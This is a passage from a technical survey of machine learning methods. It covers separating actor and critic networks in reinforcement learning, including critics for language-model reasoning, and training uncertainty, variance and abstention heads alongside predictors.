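Two networks need about twice as many parameters as one, so Cobbe and colleagues also tried PPG with a single network. They used a stop-gradient to keep the value loss from changing the shared layers during the policy phase, and removed it during the auxiliary phase. This did almost as well as two networks. They had worried that the value head would train poorly with the stop-gradient, and they attribute its success to the auxiliary phases. The result therefore supports using a stop-gradient intermittently, but provides little evidence about a permanent one.

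### Features that help the critic but mislead the policy

Raileanu and Fergus found that sharing a network can make the policy perform worse on new levels. In the Procgen game Ninja, the character earns 10 points for reaching a goal to its right. Two levels can begin with equivalent scenes, where the best action is to move right, but a trained agent takes 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. If each step discounts the reward by a factor of 0.999, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, the starting values are about 9.76 and 9.51. The critic cannot predict this difference from the layout, but it can learn to predict it from the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. In a shared network, the policy may start to rely on the background too, and then fail on levels with other backgrounds.

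Their method, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), moves the value function to its own network and puts an advantage head on the policy network instead. This head minimizes

L_A = E[(A(sₜ, aₜ) − Âₜ)²]

where the value network supplies the estimates behind Âₜ. An advantage compares one action with what the policy would usually achieve from the same state, so it depends less on how many steps remain. The policy network still gets a dense training signal, but with less reason to memorize levels. An extended version, IDAAC, also trains a classifier to tell from the policy's features which of two observations came first in an episode, and trains the features to leave that classifier guessing. After training on 200 levels per game, IDAAC set what was then the best result on unseen Procgen levels.

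Both PPG and DAAC mainly protect the policy from the value loss. Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, looked at harm in the other direction. They built a toy problem in which a network learns two unrelated functions from noisy samples:

F₁(x) = sin(5x) + noise of size σ₁

F₂(x) = cos(5x) + noise of size 1

They varied σ₁ from 0.1 to 100 and compared one network with two heads against two separate networks with the same total number of parameters. Sharing did no harm when σ₁ was low. As σ₁ rose, the shared network eventually got worse at the second function, although the data for that function had not changed. The separate networks did not have this problem, and the effect did not appear in shallower networks.

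On three Atari games, Aitchison and Sweetser found that the ratio of gradient noise to the length of the true gradient was 12.6 times higher for the policy (220.5) than for the value function (17.5). Averaging over B independent examples divides this ratio by √B. The best batch size in their search was 2,048 for the policy, the largest they tried, and 256 for the value function, the smallest they tried. Even at those sizes, the noise would be about 4.9 times the length of the true gradient for the policy and 1.1 times for the value function. PPO usually sums the two losses, which forces both functions to use the same batch size.

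Their method, Dual Network Architecture (DNA), trains separate policy and value networks with different settings. For example, it uses a higher κ for value targets to reduce bias and a lower κ for advantages to reduce noise. A third phase then trains a value head on the policy network to copy the value network's predictions, while penalizing changes to the policy. DNA did better than both PPO and PPG on a benchmark of five Atari games, but it combines several changes, so this result does not show how much of the improvement came from protecting the critic from noise.

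### What separated networks learn

Separate networks also let researchers see which features are learned for each task. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and two variants of PPG with shared and separate networks. They used mutual information, I(X; Y), to measure what the features contained. I(X; Y) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The table gives the percentage change in mutual information for PPO on Procgen when each task has its own features, Z, instead of sharing them. Z′ is the features one step later.

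| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Policy's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z; level) | Recognizing the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z; return) | Predicting the return | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); action) | Identifying the action between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | Telling consecutive states from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The policy's features came to encode more information about actions and less about which level the agent was in. The critic's features changed in the opposite direction, as the Ninja example would suggest.

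Garcin and colleagues argue that one representation generally cannot be optimal for both the policy and the critic. They call a representation optimal if it allows the lowest possible loss and has no more distinct states than that requires. Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It earns a reward for each correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The best action depends only on whether the current part is defective, so the policy needs just two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". An agent that always decides correctly will earn the full reward on every remaining part, so the critic needs to know only how many parts are left. A policy given only the critic's minimal features could not recognize defects, so its best choice would be to reject every part, which avoids ending the episode early.

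The argument depends on the requirement that the representation be as small as possible. A larger shared backbone could record both the defect and the number of remaining parts, and then both heads could be perfectly accurate. What it would lose is compression, and Garcin and colleagues connect that loss to overfitting with a bound:

return on training levels − return on all levels ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; level) / n)

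Here Z is the policy's representation, n is the number of training levels, and the values lie between −D/2 and D/2. Features that contain more information about the level raise the upper bound on the gap, but the gap itself may not grow. For a large network, the bound is therefore a stronger argument about generalization than about whether both heads can fit their training data. A small network may also lack the capacity to fit both.

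In their experiments, PPO with separate networks did better on Procgen than PPO with a shared network, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. This contradicts Cobbe and colleagues' finding that separating the networks without other changes badly hurts PPO on the same benchmark. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, so neither result establishes a general rule about sharing.

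Garcin and colleagues help explain why PPG can benefit from putting value information back into the policy network. This improved performance only when the auxiliary phase used large, varied batches, which encourage features that work across levels. The same number of updates on less varied data mostly increased the information the features carried about particular levels.

The critic also still influences the policy after the two are separated. The policy's features held 37% more information about returns after separation, although no value loss was training them. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the advantages, through which the critic steered the policy toward situations that contained more information about returns. The fraction of that information captured by the policy's features did not change significantly. When the researchers gave the critic an extra objective that favored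 value information, the resulting shift in the data usually made the policy worse.

### Separate critics for language models

When a language model is trained to reason, a state is the question plus all the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the only reward often comes at the end, when a program checks the answer. The critic is usually a second model as large as the policy. In *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a system that carries out long tasks on a computer's command line, the policy has 122 billion parameters. The critic has the same architecture but outputs a single number instead of text, and the two models alternate on the same hardware.

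*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a critic added 27–40% to the time per policy update, compared with a version of GRPO. GRPO avoids a critic by sampling several answers to each question and using their average reward as the baseline. But it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas a good critic could show which steps helped.

Separate weights remove the gradient conflict between the two tasks. Recent results suggest that they don't make the critic reliable.

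### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared critics' predictions with direct estimates of the true values. They trained the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems, stopped its answers at 19 intermediate points, and had the model finish from each point 128 to 256 times. The share of correct endings estimates the true value at that point. These values often jumped within an answer, for instance when the model made or fixed a mistake, but the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this value flattening.

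Part of their explanation comes from the loss. With one final reward R, and with γ = κ = 1, the critic's target is R at every token of the answer. Let vₜ be its prediction at token t of an answer with T tokens, and let v̄ be the average of those predictions. Write vₜ − R as (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R) and square it. The cross term is 2(v̄ − R)(vₜ − v̄), which sums to zero over the answer because deviations from an average always do. This leaves

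(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalizes any variation. Suppose the answer is correct (R = 1) and the critic predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the solution progresses. The loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. Predicting 0.5 throughout would give 0.25.

This penalty does not make a flat critic optimal across many answers. Suppose every answer starts with a 50% chance of success, and halfway through, the chance moves to either 90% or 10% with equal probability. A critic that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25. One that outputs the true values has an average loss of 0.25 in the first half and 0.09 in the second, or 0.17 overall. With enough data, and features that distinguish the two cases, minimizing squared error still leads the critic to the true values. The penalty can do lasting damage only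 if the differences are hard for the critic to learn.

Li and colleagues suggest why a value head might struggle. Two neighboring states in an answer differ by a single token, so their hidden states are very similar. For a linear value head v = w·h, the gradient at token t is 2(vₜ − R)hₜ, so similar hidden states produce nearly the same update. Updates from thousands of tokens then push the predictions in almost the same direction. The measured gradients were most alike at nearby tokens, which fits this account. Value predictions also flattened outside language models, in a maze game where the true values are known, and the flattening was worse in larger mazes.

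Their remedy, SP³O, applies the value loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus 95% for long answers. The critic still makes a prediction at every token. The table shows average accuracy on seven math benchmarks and six non-math reasoning benchmarks.

| Model and test | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, other reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
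| Qwen3-8B-Base, math | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, other reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

With the smaller model, the critic's squared error in tracking changes within an answer fell by 36% at the 30% point, 11% at the 60% point and 21% at the 90% point. SP³O trains on these same points, so the improvement could differ elsewhere. Using up to eight points worked about as well as using three, while using 16 or 64 brought performance back toward that of ordinary PPO.

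The choice of points mattered too. Training on three random points gave 36.6% accuracy on math, slightly worse than training on every token. Random points relax the variance penalty about as much as fixed ones, so relaxing it can't fully explain the gains. Adding the point near the end of long answers raised math accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and cut repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%, which suggests that covering the end of an answer is useful in itself.

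Li and colleagues' setup implies that their critic is a separate network, though they don't say so outright. The critic has its own parameters, hidden states and learning rate, and it trains alone for 20 batches before the policy starts training. If so, flattening is a form of collapse that can happen without a shared network. The collapse is only partial, because the critic's average prediction for an answer became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones even as its predictions within each answer grew flatter. A developer who checked only AUROC over whole answers would see the critic improve and miss the flattening.

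*TPPO*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a similar failure, but it shares several authors with the work on flattening, so it isn't independent confirmation. Wang and colleagues tested whether a PPO critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the true value between two points in an answer. It did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, when guessing would give 50%. In one example, the model wrote a false claim that cut its estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by 4.

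Their solution has the critic output changes instead of separate values. If each answer is simply right or wrong, Bayes' rule gives the effect of one token a on the true value V:

logit V(after) − logit V(before) = log [P(a | success) / P(a | failure)]

TPPO's critic produces one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum from a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), to a probability p. If V, the estimated probability of success, is 0.5 and successful answers are three times as likely as failed ones to continue with the next token, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and V becomes 0.75. Average math accuracy rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

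These gains are surprisingly large given how little the critic improved in a controlled test. With the policy held fixed, the new design raised directional accuracy only from 50.7% to 52.7%. The critics differed more during training: at the later checkpoints, the share of advantages with the correct sign was 15 to 20 percentage points higher with TPPO. A better overall estimate of success may therefore matter more here than tracking each rise and fall.

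Flattening may not affect every critic equally. Shen and colleagues also trained their critic toward the final reward at every token, yet in the examples they show, its prediction rises when the answer narrows down the possibilities and again when it reaches the result. That critic belonged to a model with 35 billion parameters and had been pretrained on about 7 billion tokens of earlier answers. A few examples can't establish how often its predictions track this progress, but they suggest that size and pretraining are worth testing as remedies for flattening.

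### Starting a new critic

A new value head starts with arbitrary predictions, so a policy that trains on them from the first step gets inaccurate advantage estimates. Many recent systems therefore train the critic before using it to update the policy, a step called critic warm-up.

Yang and colleagues, in their work on T1, measured the effect with explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(return − V) / Var(return)

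A critic's explained variance is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are constant. Below 0, subtracting the predictions makes the advantages noisier than using no critic. A critic without warm-up started at −33.6, meaning that the variance of its errors was almost 35 times that of the returns, and it was below 0 at 30 of 58 recorded steps. A critic that first trained for one full pass over a separate set of tasks never fell below 0 and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. Warm-up may not explain the whole difference, because the two runs also used different tasks and rewards. The run without warm-up rewarded only complete success, while the other gave credit for each check that the agent's work passed.

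A better critic also did not always produce a better policy. In smaller runs with 27 billion parameters, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times that of the policy increased the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues turned to the training data instead.

The critic's warm-up data also matters. Shen and colleagues found that only 5.0% of their initial policy's very long answers (over 24,000 tokens) were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained only on the early answers could learn to treat length as a sign of failure and then discourage the long, correct answers the policy starts to produce. When they added answers from stronger policies to the warm-up data, the critic was more accurate early in training and the policy learned faster. The final scores were close, at 80.8 against 79.9, and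 the better critic was also trained on five times as many answers. The gap between the two critics narrowed as the weaker one learned from new data.

### When a new head's gradient triggers clipping

Shen and colleagues also identified a problem with gradient clipping in a new critic. For a linear head v = w·h with error e = v − R, the two relevant gradients are

∇_w = e·h and ∇_h = e·w

The gradient for the head's own weights, w, grows with the hidden state h, while the gradient that enters the backbone grows with w, which starts small in a new head. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the head had only 2,048 parameters but produced over 99% of the squared length of the total gradient during the first ten updates, so the backbone's gradient was less than a tenth as long as the total. Clipping the two together therefore slows the backbone's learning, and in a network shared with the policy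 it would slow the policy's learning too.

With a gradient clipping limit of 1, a common setting for policies, 99.7% of warm-up steps exceeded the limit. Raising the limit to 10 reduced that to 12.5%. The final value loss was 0.20 with either limit and with no clipping. The limit may have made so little difference because an optimizer like Adam largely cancels a steady rescaling of the gradients.

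The head's starting weights had a clearer effect. Reducing their typical size from 0.01 to about 0.0005 lowered the average loss over the first 20 steps from 0.72 to 0.45, and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. It also cut the share of steps over a clipping limit of 10 from 26.3% to 0.3%. A developer can therefore avoid most of the problem by starting the head with small weights, without finding the right clipping limit.

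### A robot policy that keeps its value heads

Some recent systems still share a network between the value heads and the policy. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a robot policy that folds clothes with two arms. It won the simulation round of a 2026 competition against 61 other teams, succeeding in 79.6% of trials, and came second in the final with real robots. Several small linear heads take their input from one position in the policy's vision-language backbone and predict the chance of success, how much of the task is complete, and other quantities. There is no separate critic. The heads' gradients flow into the backbone, but their loss weights are small. The success head has a weight of 0.05, compared with 1.0 for the arm movements.

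The heads overfitted badly, so Larchenko penalized large weights in them and moved the success labels slightly toward the average success rate for each type of garment. The heads also receive only the camera images, so they can't rely on the robot's joint positions.

The way the policy samples its training data would also make a success head overconfident. Training picks each moment of past experience with a probability proportional to e^A, where A is the moment's advantage, limited to between −2 and 2. The best moments therefore appear up to e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the worst, so successes would be overrepresented in the head's training data. Larchenko corrects for this by giving the moments that appear more often less weight in the heads' losses, while leaving the movement loss unchanged.

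The advantages also allow for an unreliable head. Instead of subtracting the whole prediction V̂ from the return G, Larchenko subtracts a fraction α of it. The fraction that minimizes the variance is

α = Cov(G, V̂) / Var(V̂)

If V̂ is the true value plus independent noise with the same variance, α is 0.5. If V̂ is pure noise, α is 0, so the policy would ignore the head.

This success seems to conflict with An and colleagues' finding that a head's gradient harmed a similar backbone, but the harm was mostly to the robot's ability to follow written instructions, which Larchenko's policy does not take. Larchenko also did not test the policy with a stop-gradient or a separate critic, either of which might have worked better.

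## Uncertainty heads trained alongside a predictor

An uncertainty head estimates how wrong the network's own prediction is likely to be. As with a critic, its targets change while the network learns. A classifier already uses the softmax function to turn its raw scores into probabilities, and the largest probability works as a confidence score. A separate head is worth training only if it beats that score, or if the main task doesn't produce one, as when predicting a temperature.

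Predictions go wrong for two main reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a photo is too blurred for anyone to identify what it shows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data can reduce it. A head that is good at detecting one kind may be useless for detecting the other.

### Predicting the network's own loss

In loss prediction, a head u reads the features h and tries to output the main loss for each example:

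L = L_main + (u(h) − L̄_main)²

The bar means that training treats the main loss as a constant in the second term. Without it, the second term would also have a gradient with respect to the main loss, so whenever the head predicted too high a loss, training could close the gap by making the classifier worse.

Squared error is lowest when u equals the average loss over all examples with the same features. Suppose a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on clear photos and 0.5 on ambiguous ones. Its cross-entropy losses are 0.11 and 0.69, so the head should learn to output those values. If the loss is instead 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, u estimates the probability of error, as the assistant's error predictor does.

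The head's gradient can still reach the backbone through h. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) took a pretrained vision transformer, a common type of image network, and trained it further on ImageNet with a classification head and a loss-prediction head. The gradients of the two heads interfered, and both heads got worse as training went on. The existing workaround was to stop early, at roughly epoch 12, which rules out long training on larger datasets.

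Other uncertainty methods have the same problem as loss prediction. Kirchhof's thesis, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), describes a benchmark of eleven methods on two kinds of backbone. For 15 of the 22 combinations, the settings that gave the most accurate image retrieval did not give the best uncertainty estimates. One method has, in theory, a single optimum for both tasks, but in practice the two tasks' gradients pulled the backbone in different directions, and the retrieval gradient was orders of magnitude larger.

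Kirchhof tried PCGrad on the conflict, but it did not work in preliminary experiments, for which the thesis gives no figures. A stop-gradient was simpler and performed best. Kirchhof and colleagues made four changes to loss prediction:

1. They put a stop-gradient between the backbone and the uncertainty head.
2. They trained the head to the end instead of stopping early.
3. They froze a pretrained backbone and stored its features, so that the head could train without running the backbone again. For a large model this cut training from 18 days to about two and a half hours on one GPU.
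4. They replaced the squared error with a ranking loss.

The ranking loss takes two images and compares the head's output for the one with the higher main loss, u_hard, with its output for the other, u_easy:

L_rank = max(0, 0.1 − (u_hard − u_easy))

The head's training loss is zero once the harder image scores at least 0.1 higher than the easier one. This makes the head independent of the units of the main loss, but its output is uncalibrated. An output of 0.3 does not mean an expected loss of 0.3, so a developer who needs probabilities has to calibrate the scores afterward.

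The test images were photos of birds, cars and products from datasets that the network had not trained on. Retrieval accuracy was the share of images whose nearest neighbor, by features, belonged to the same class. Uncertainty quality was the AUROC with which the head ranked images with a wrong neighbor above images with a right one. Retrieval accuracy rose by 0.065 ± 0.012, and uncertainty quality by 0.021 ± 0.030. The margins are the largest deviation from the median over five random seeds, so the main task clearly improved, but the head may not have improved at all.

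The new version never trains the backbone, so the 0.065 gain mostly measures how much joint training had damaged features that were good to begin with. It also froze the backbone, changed the loss and added the stop-gradient all at once, which makes it hard to credit the improvement to any one of them. A separate run, in which the backbone kept training on classification, gives more direct evidence for the stop-gradient. With the stop-gradient in place, both heads improved steadily, without the earlier decline.

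Training on a larger dataset improved the uncertainty head at least as much as removing the conflict did. Switching from the usual 1,000-class ImageNet to a version with about 21,000 classes raised uncertainty quality by another 0.028 ± 0.014.

Kirchhof and colleagues compared the uncertainty head with a score that needs no extra head, the entropy of the 21,000-class classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. The two performed similarly. The head did better on seven of twelve new datasets and the entropy score on five, while on the training dataset the head reached 0.791 and the entropy score 0.798. The head is more practical because computing the entropy requires keeping the classifier's last layer, which alone has 17 million parameters and which a developer who only wants the features would normally discard.

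### Variance heads

When the main task is to predict a number, there is no softmax score to fall back on. A variance head fills the gap. The network outputs a prediction μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which is the squared error to expect for that input. Both usually train on one loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

This is the formula behind uncertainty weighting, except that σ varies by input instead of by task. For a given error, the loss is again lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the head should learn high variances where the data are noisy.

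The trouble is in the gradient that the prediction receives:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

Dividing the error by a large predicted variance weakens the signal to correct it. The table shows the size of the gradient under three losses for an easy point with an error of 0.1 and a hard point with an error of 1, assuming the variance head is accurate about both. The third loss is a remedy explained below.

| Point | Error | Predicted variance | Squared error | Likelihood | β-NLL, β = 0.5 |
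|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hard point's gradient is ten times the easy point's under squared error, but only a tenth of it under the likelihood. The model then fits the easy point even better, so that point's variance falls and its share of the gradient grows again.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) observed this on a sine wave with a little noise in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. A network trained on squared error fit the curve within 100,000 updates. A network trained on the likelihood still fit part of the curve badly after 10 million, and its uncertainty head accounted for the error by predicting a high variance there. The true curve is still the best solution under the likelihood, so the problem is in the optimization. In effect, the division by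 σ² had cut the chance of sampling a point from the badly fit region from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

An input can be hard to predict without being noisy. In a task of predicting how an object would slide, a fraction of the examples had little influence on likelihood training. Seitzer and colleagues found that these examples were the most important ones because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions.

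The proposed remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the prediction becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β), so β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood gradient and β = 1 gives the squared-error gradient. With β = 0.5, average prediction error fell by two-thirds on the sliding task and by about 40% on a simulated robot arm, and the likelihood scores also improved. Some harm seems to remain. Plain squared error was the most accurate method, or statistically tied with it, on all 12 small standard datasets tested, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the ordinary likelihood.

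Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, removed the harm altogether with two changes. They multiplied the prediction's gradient by σ², which cancels the division, and put a stop-gradient between the backbone and the variance head. Both changes are needed. With only the stop-gradient, σ² would still divide the prediction's gradient into the backbone, so the variance head would still affect how much the backbone learns from each example. The rescaling alone is close to β = 1 and would still let the variance head's own gradient change the backbone.

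With both, the updates to the backbone and the prediction are the same at every step as in a network with no variance head, given the same random seed. Clipping all the gradients together would break this equivalence. Stirn and colleagues use the equivalence to prove that adding the head can't make the predictions less accurate. The proof covers only the main task, so it doesn't establish whether the head gets the features it needs.

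In more recent experiments on several kinds of data, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally did not see the optimization problem attributed to the likelihood. Many existing methods performed well if training continued until the predictions stopped improving. Stopping too soon can't fully explain the earlier failures, since 10 million updates were not enough for the sine wave. The harm probably depends on the network and the data.

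Jordahn and colleagues did find a serious failure in the other direction, where the main task ruins the head. A large network can fit every training example exactly, noise included. The errors then go to zero, and the gradient for the variance becomes

∂L/∂σ² = 1/(2σ²)

When the predictor fits its training data exactly, the derivative of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with respect to the variance is always positive, so training keeps pushing the variance down, and the push gets stronger as the variance shrinks. The head ends up predicting almost no uncertainty for every input, including new ones on which the network makes real errors. Adjusting the variances on held-out data, which the predictor has not fitted, corrects their scale. Loss prediction can fail in the same way, because a network with almost no training loss gives its head only near-zero targets.

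### Hints at a price

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, found a way to train a confidence head without any confidence labels. During training, the network can buy part of the correct answer. A confidence branch outputs a number c between 0 and 1, and the loss uses a blend of the classifier's probabilities p and the true label y:

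p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

L = −log p′(true class) − λ log c

When c = 1, the blend is just the classifier's own prediction and the penalty, −λ log c, is zero. As c falls, the blend moves toward the right answer and the penalty rises. The branch should learn to output low values on inputs that the classifier would get wrong.

A little algebra shows when buying pays off. Suppose the classifier gives the true class a probability q. The blended probability is 1 − c(1 − q), and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to c to zero gives

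c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − q)), with a maximum of 1

If q is above 1/(1 + λ), hints aren't worth their price and the best c is 1. With λ = 0.5 that threshold is 0.67. An image with q = 0.9 gets c = 1, and one with q = 0.2 gets c = 0.42. (The branch doesn't know the label, so in practice it can only learn what pays on average for inputs that look alike.)

The formula also explains the main failure that DeVries and Taylor observed. As the classifier improves, more training images pass the threshold, until the head collapses to c close to 1 for every input, and nothing in its loss reverses this. To fix this, they set a budget for the average confidence penalty and lower λ when the penalty falls below it, so that hints are penalized less. At λ = 0.05, for example, the threshold is 0.95, so the branch again has to distinguish good predictions from slightly worse ones.

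The budget keeps c informative but makes it hard to interpret as a probability. If the average of −log c must be 0.3, the typical confidence is about 0.74 whether the classifier is right 60% of the time or 99%. On noisier data with the same budget, the lowest confidence values rose, even though more inputs were ambiguous.

Like a large variance, hints weaken learning on hard examples. The classifier's gradient has size c/p′ instead of 1/q. For the image with q = 0.2, the hint reduces the gradient from 5 to 0.63, a drop of seven-eighths. DeVries and Taylor found that networks relied on the hinted labels instead of learning complicated boundaries between classes. They avoided this by giving hints on only half of each batch.

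A third problem arose on small datasets, where the network learned to classify every training image correctly. With no mistakes left to learn from, the branch began to give low confidence to easy images. Cropping, flipping and partly masking the training images created enough errors to prevent this. With these fixes, the confidence branch beat the largest softmax probability at detecting images from other datasets in almost all of the paper's tests. That result depended on a self-adjusting penalty for hints, withholding hints half the time, and altering the training images to make them harder, none of which are part of the basic loss.

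### Choosing when to abstain

Sometimes an operator doesn't need a confidence score, only a decision about whether the model should answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained that decision directly. Their network has a prediction head, a selection head g that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary head that makes the same predictions as the first but is used only in training. The developer picks a target coverage, which is the share of inputs the network should answer. The loss for the first two heads is

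L_select = Σ g(x)·ℓ(x) / Σ g(x) + 32 · max(0, target − coverage)²

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example and coverage is the average of g. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2. Answering all of them gives an average loss of 0.65. Rejecting the last one gives 0.2 at 75% coverage, with no penalty if the target is 70%.

A rejected image, however, contributes nothing to the prediction head's gradient. The selection head could settle on which images to reject before the backbone has learned useful features, and the network would then never learn to handle them. The auxiliary head is there to prevent this. It trains on every image with an ordinary loss, and the total is half of each:

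L = ½ L_select + ½ L_auxiliary

In its original tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, SelectiveNet misclassified 0.32% of the images it answered at 70% coverage. An ordinary classifier that rejected the images with the lowest softmax scores misclassified 0.42%. On photos of cats and dogs at 80% coverage, the figures were 0.35% for SelectiveNet and 0.68% for the ordinary classifier.

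These comparisons changed both the network and the score that decides what to reject. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) separates them by ignoring SelectiveNet's selection head and using the same network's softmax score to reject images. The table shows the error rate at 70% coverage on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network | Score used to reject images | Error |
|---|---|---|
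| SelectiveNet | Selection head | 3.38% |
| Ordinary classifier | Softmax | 2.83% |
| SelectiveNet | Softmax | 2.21% |

The selection head was the worst of the three. Training with it produced a better classifier, but the classifier's own score was better than the head at choosing which images to answer. SelectiveNet also failed at low coverage, where it was meant to answer only 10–20% of images. A developer could reasonably keep SelectiveNet's training method and discard its selection head.

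Softmax scores aren't always a strong baseline, though. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) compares methods that compute a new confidence score from a trained classifier's outputs. For one ImageNet model, such a method raised the AUROC for telling right and wrong answers apart from 0.774 to 0.873 without retraining. A new head should therefore have to beat the corrected score, not just the raw one.

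Other designs drop the separate head and add an "unknown" class to the classifier's own output. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty whenever a wrong class gets more probability than "unknown". If the most likely wrong class has 0.3 and "unknown" has 0.1, the penalty has a weight of 0.2. The penalty disappears once "unknown" reaches 0.3. The loss also gives less weight to easy examples, which would otherwise keep pushing the classifier toward overconfidence.

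In experiments by Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, earlier calibration training methods that combined several losses in two phases classified well but trained unstably and were less well calibrated, while single-loss methods were stable and better calibrated but less accurate. The researchers report that their own method balances these goals better on four image benchmarks. It still has two settings to tune for each dataset and network, and a stop-gradient can't separate the two tasks because "unknown" shares the classifier's output layer.

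### Feature collapse

A stop-gradient protects the main task, but it limits the head to the features the main task produces. A classifier's loss falls further if the backbone maps every cat to one point and every dog to another, far away, so training does little to preserve the differences between two pictures of cats. A blurred photo of a cat, or a photo of an unfamiliar animal such as a fox, may then have the same features as a sharp photo of a cat and get the same uncertainty. This problem, called feature collapse, happens in the backbone, whereas the hint branch's collapse happened in its own output.

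Kirchhof and colleagues trained a detached head that gave higher uncertainty scores to images that people found ambiguous (AUROC 0.701), but its scores were no higher for images from new datasets than for images from its training dataset (AUROC 0.503, or chance). They consider this an advantage because every image in a new dataset is unfamiliar, and scores that rose with unfamiliarity would hide the differences between clear and ambiguous images. An operator who wants warnings about unfamiliar inputs would consider it a failure. Feature collapse could explain this result but may not be its cause, since the head also trained only on familiar images and its loss did not reward detecting unfamiliar ones.

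Jordahn and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for variance heads than for classifiers. A smooth classifier can't be certain right next to the boundary between two classes. If its raw score z changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, then |z| is at most Kr at a distance r from the boundary. With K = 2 and r = 0.5, the probability has to stay between 0.27 and 0.73. A variance head has no such limit, because the variance is a separate output that a smooth prediction doesn't constrain.

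Their example has two inputs, one that determines the average outcome and one that determines the noise:

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε, where ε is random with mean 0 and variance 1

Keeping x₂ doesn't help a backbone trained to predict y. If b = 1 and x₂ is equally often 1 or 3, the true variance is 1 in half the cases and 81 in the other half. Once the backbone has dropped x₂, the best any head can do is output the average, 41, for every input.

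Even if the information survives, a simple head may not be able to extract it. A linear head's output can only rise or fall along one direction in the features, so it can't represent a variance that is low in the middle of a region and grows on every side.

One remedy is to train the backbone to preserve distances between inputs, but this changes how the main model trains. Jordahn and colleagues instead looked for the information in intermediate layers, which they hoped would still have what the last layer had lost. They trained the predictor in the ordinary way, froze it, fitted a linear variance head to each layer using held-out data, and averaged the resulting predictive distributions. The table compares the negative log-likelihood of this and other methods (lower is better) on four properties of small molecules from the QM9 dataset. The detached head is the method of Stirn and colleagues.

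| Property | Same variance for every input | Joint likelihood training | Detached head | Heads on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizability | −0.41 | −1.36 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Internal energy at absolute zero | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Enthalpy | −2.85 | −2.85 | −1.92 | −3.46 |
| Free energy | −2.74 | −2.84 | −1.48 | −3.16 |

On three of these properties, the detached head scored worse than assigning every molecule the same variance. Collapse is a plausible explanation, because this head reads only the last layer and can't change its features. The heads on all layers can't influence the backbone either, and they did best on the same three properties. But they also trained on data that the predictor had not fitted, and averaging several heads helps in itself, so we can't tell from the table how much of their gain came from reading earlier layers.

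The method suits large scientific models that take a lot of compute to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues also used it on large pretrained models of the forces between atoms, where it added uncertainty estimates without changing the original predictions.

Joint training still did better on polarizability, where it also helped the main task. The average prediction error was 0.044 with joint likelihood training and 0.077 for the network trained with a single variance, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

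## What proper scoring rules guarantee for a head

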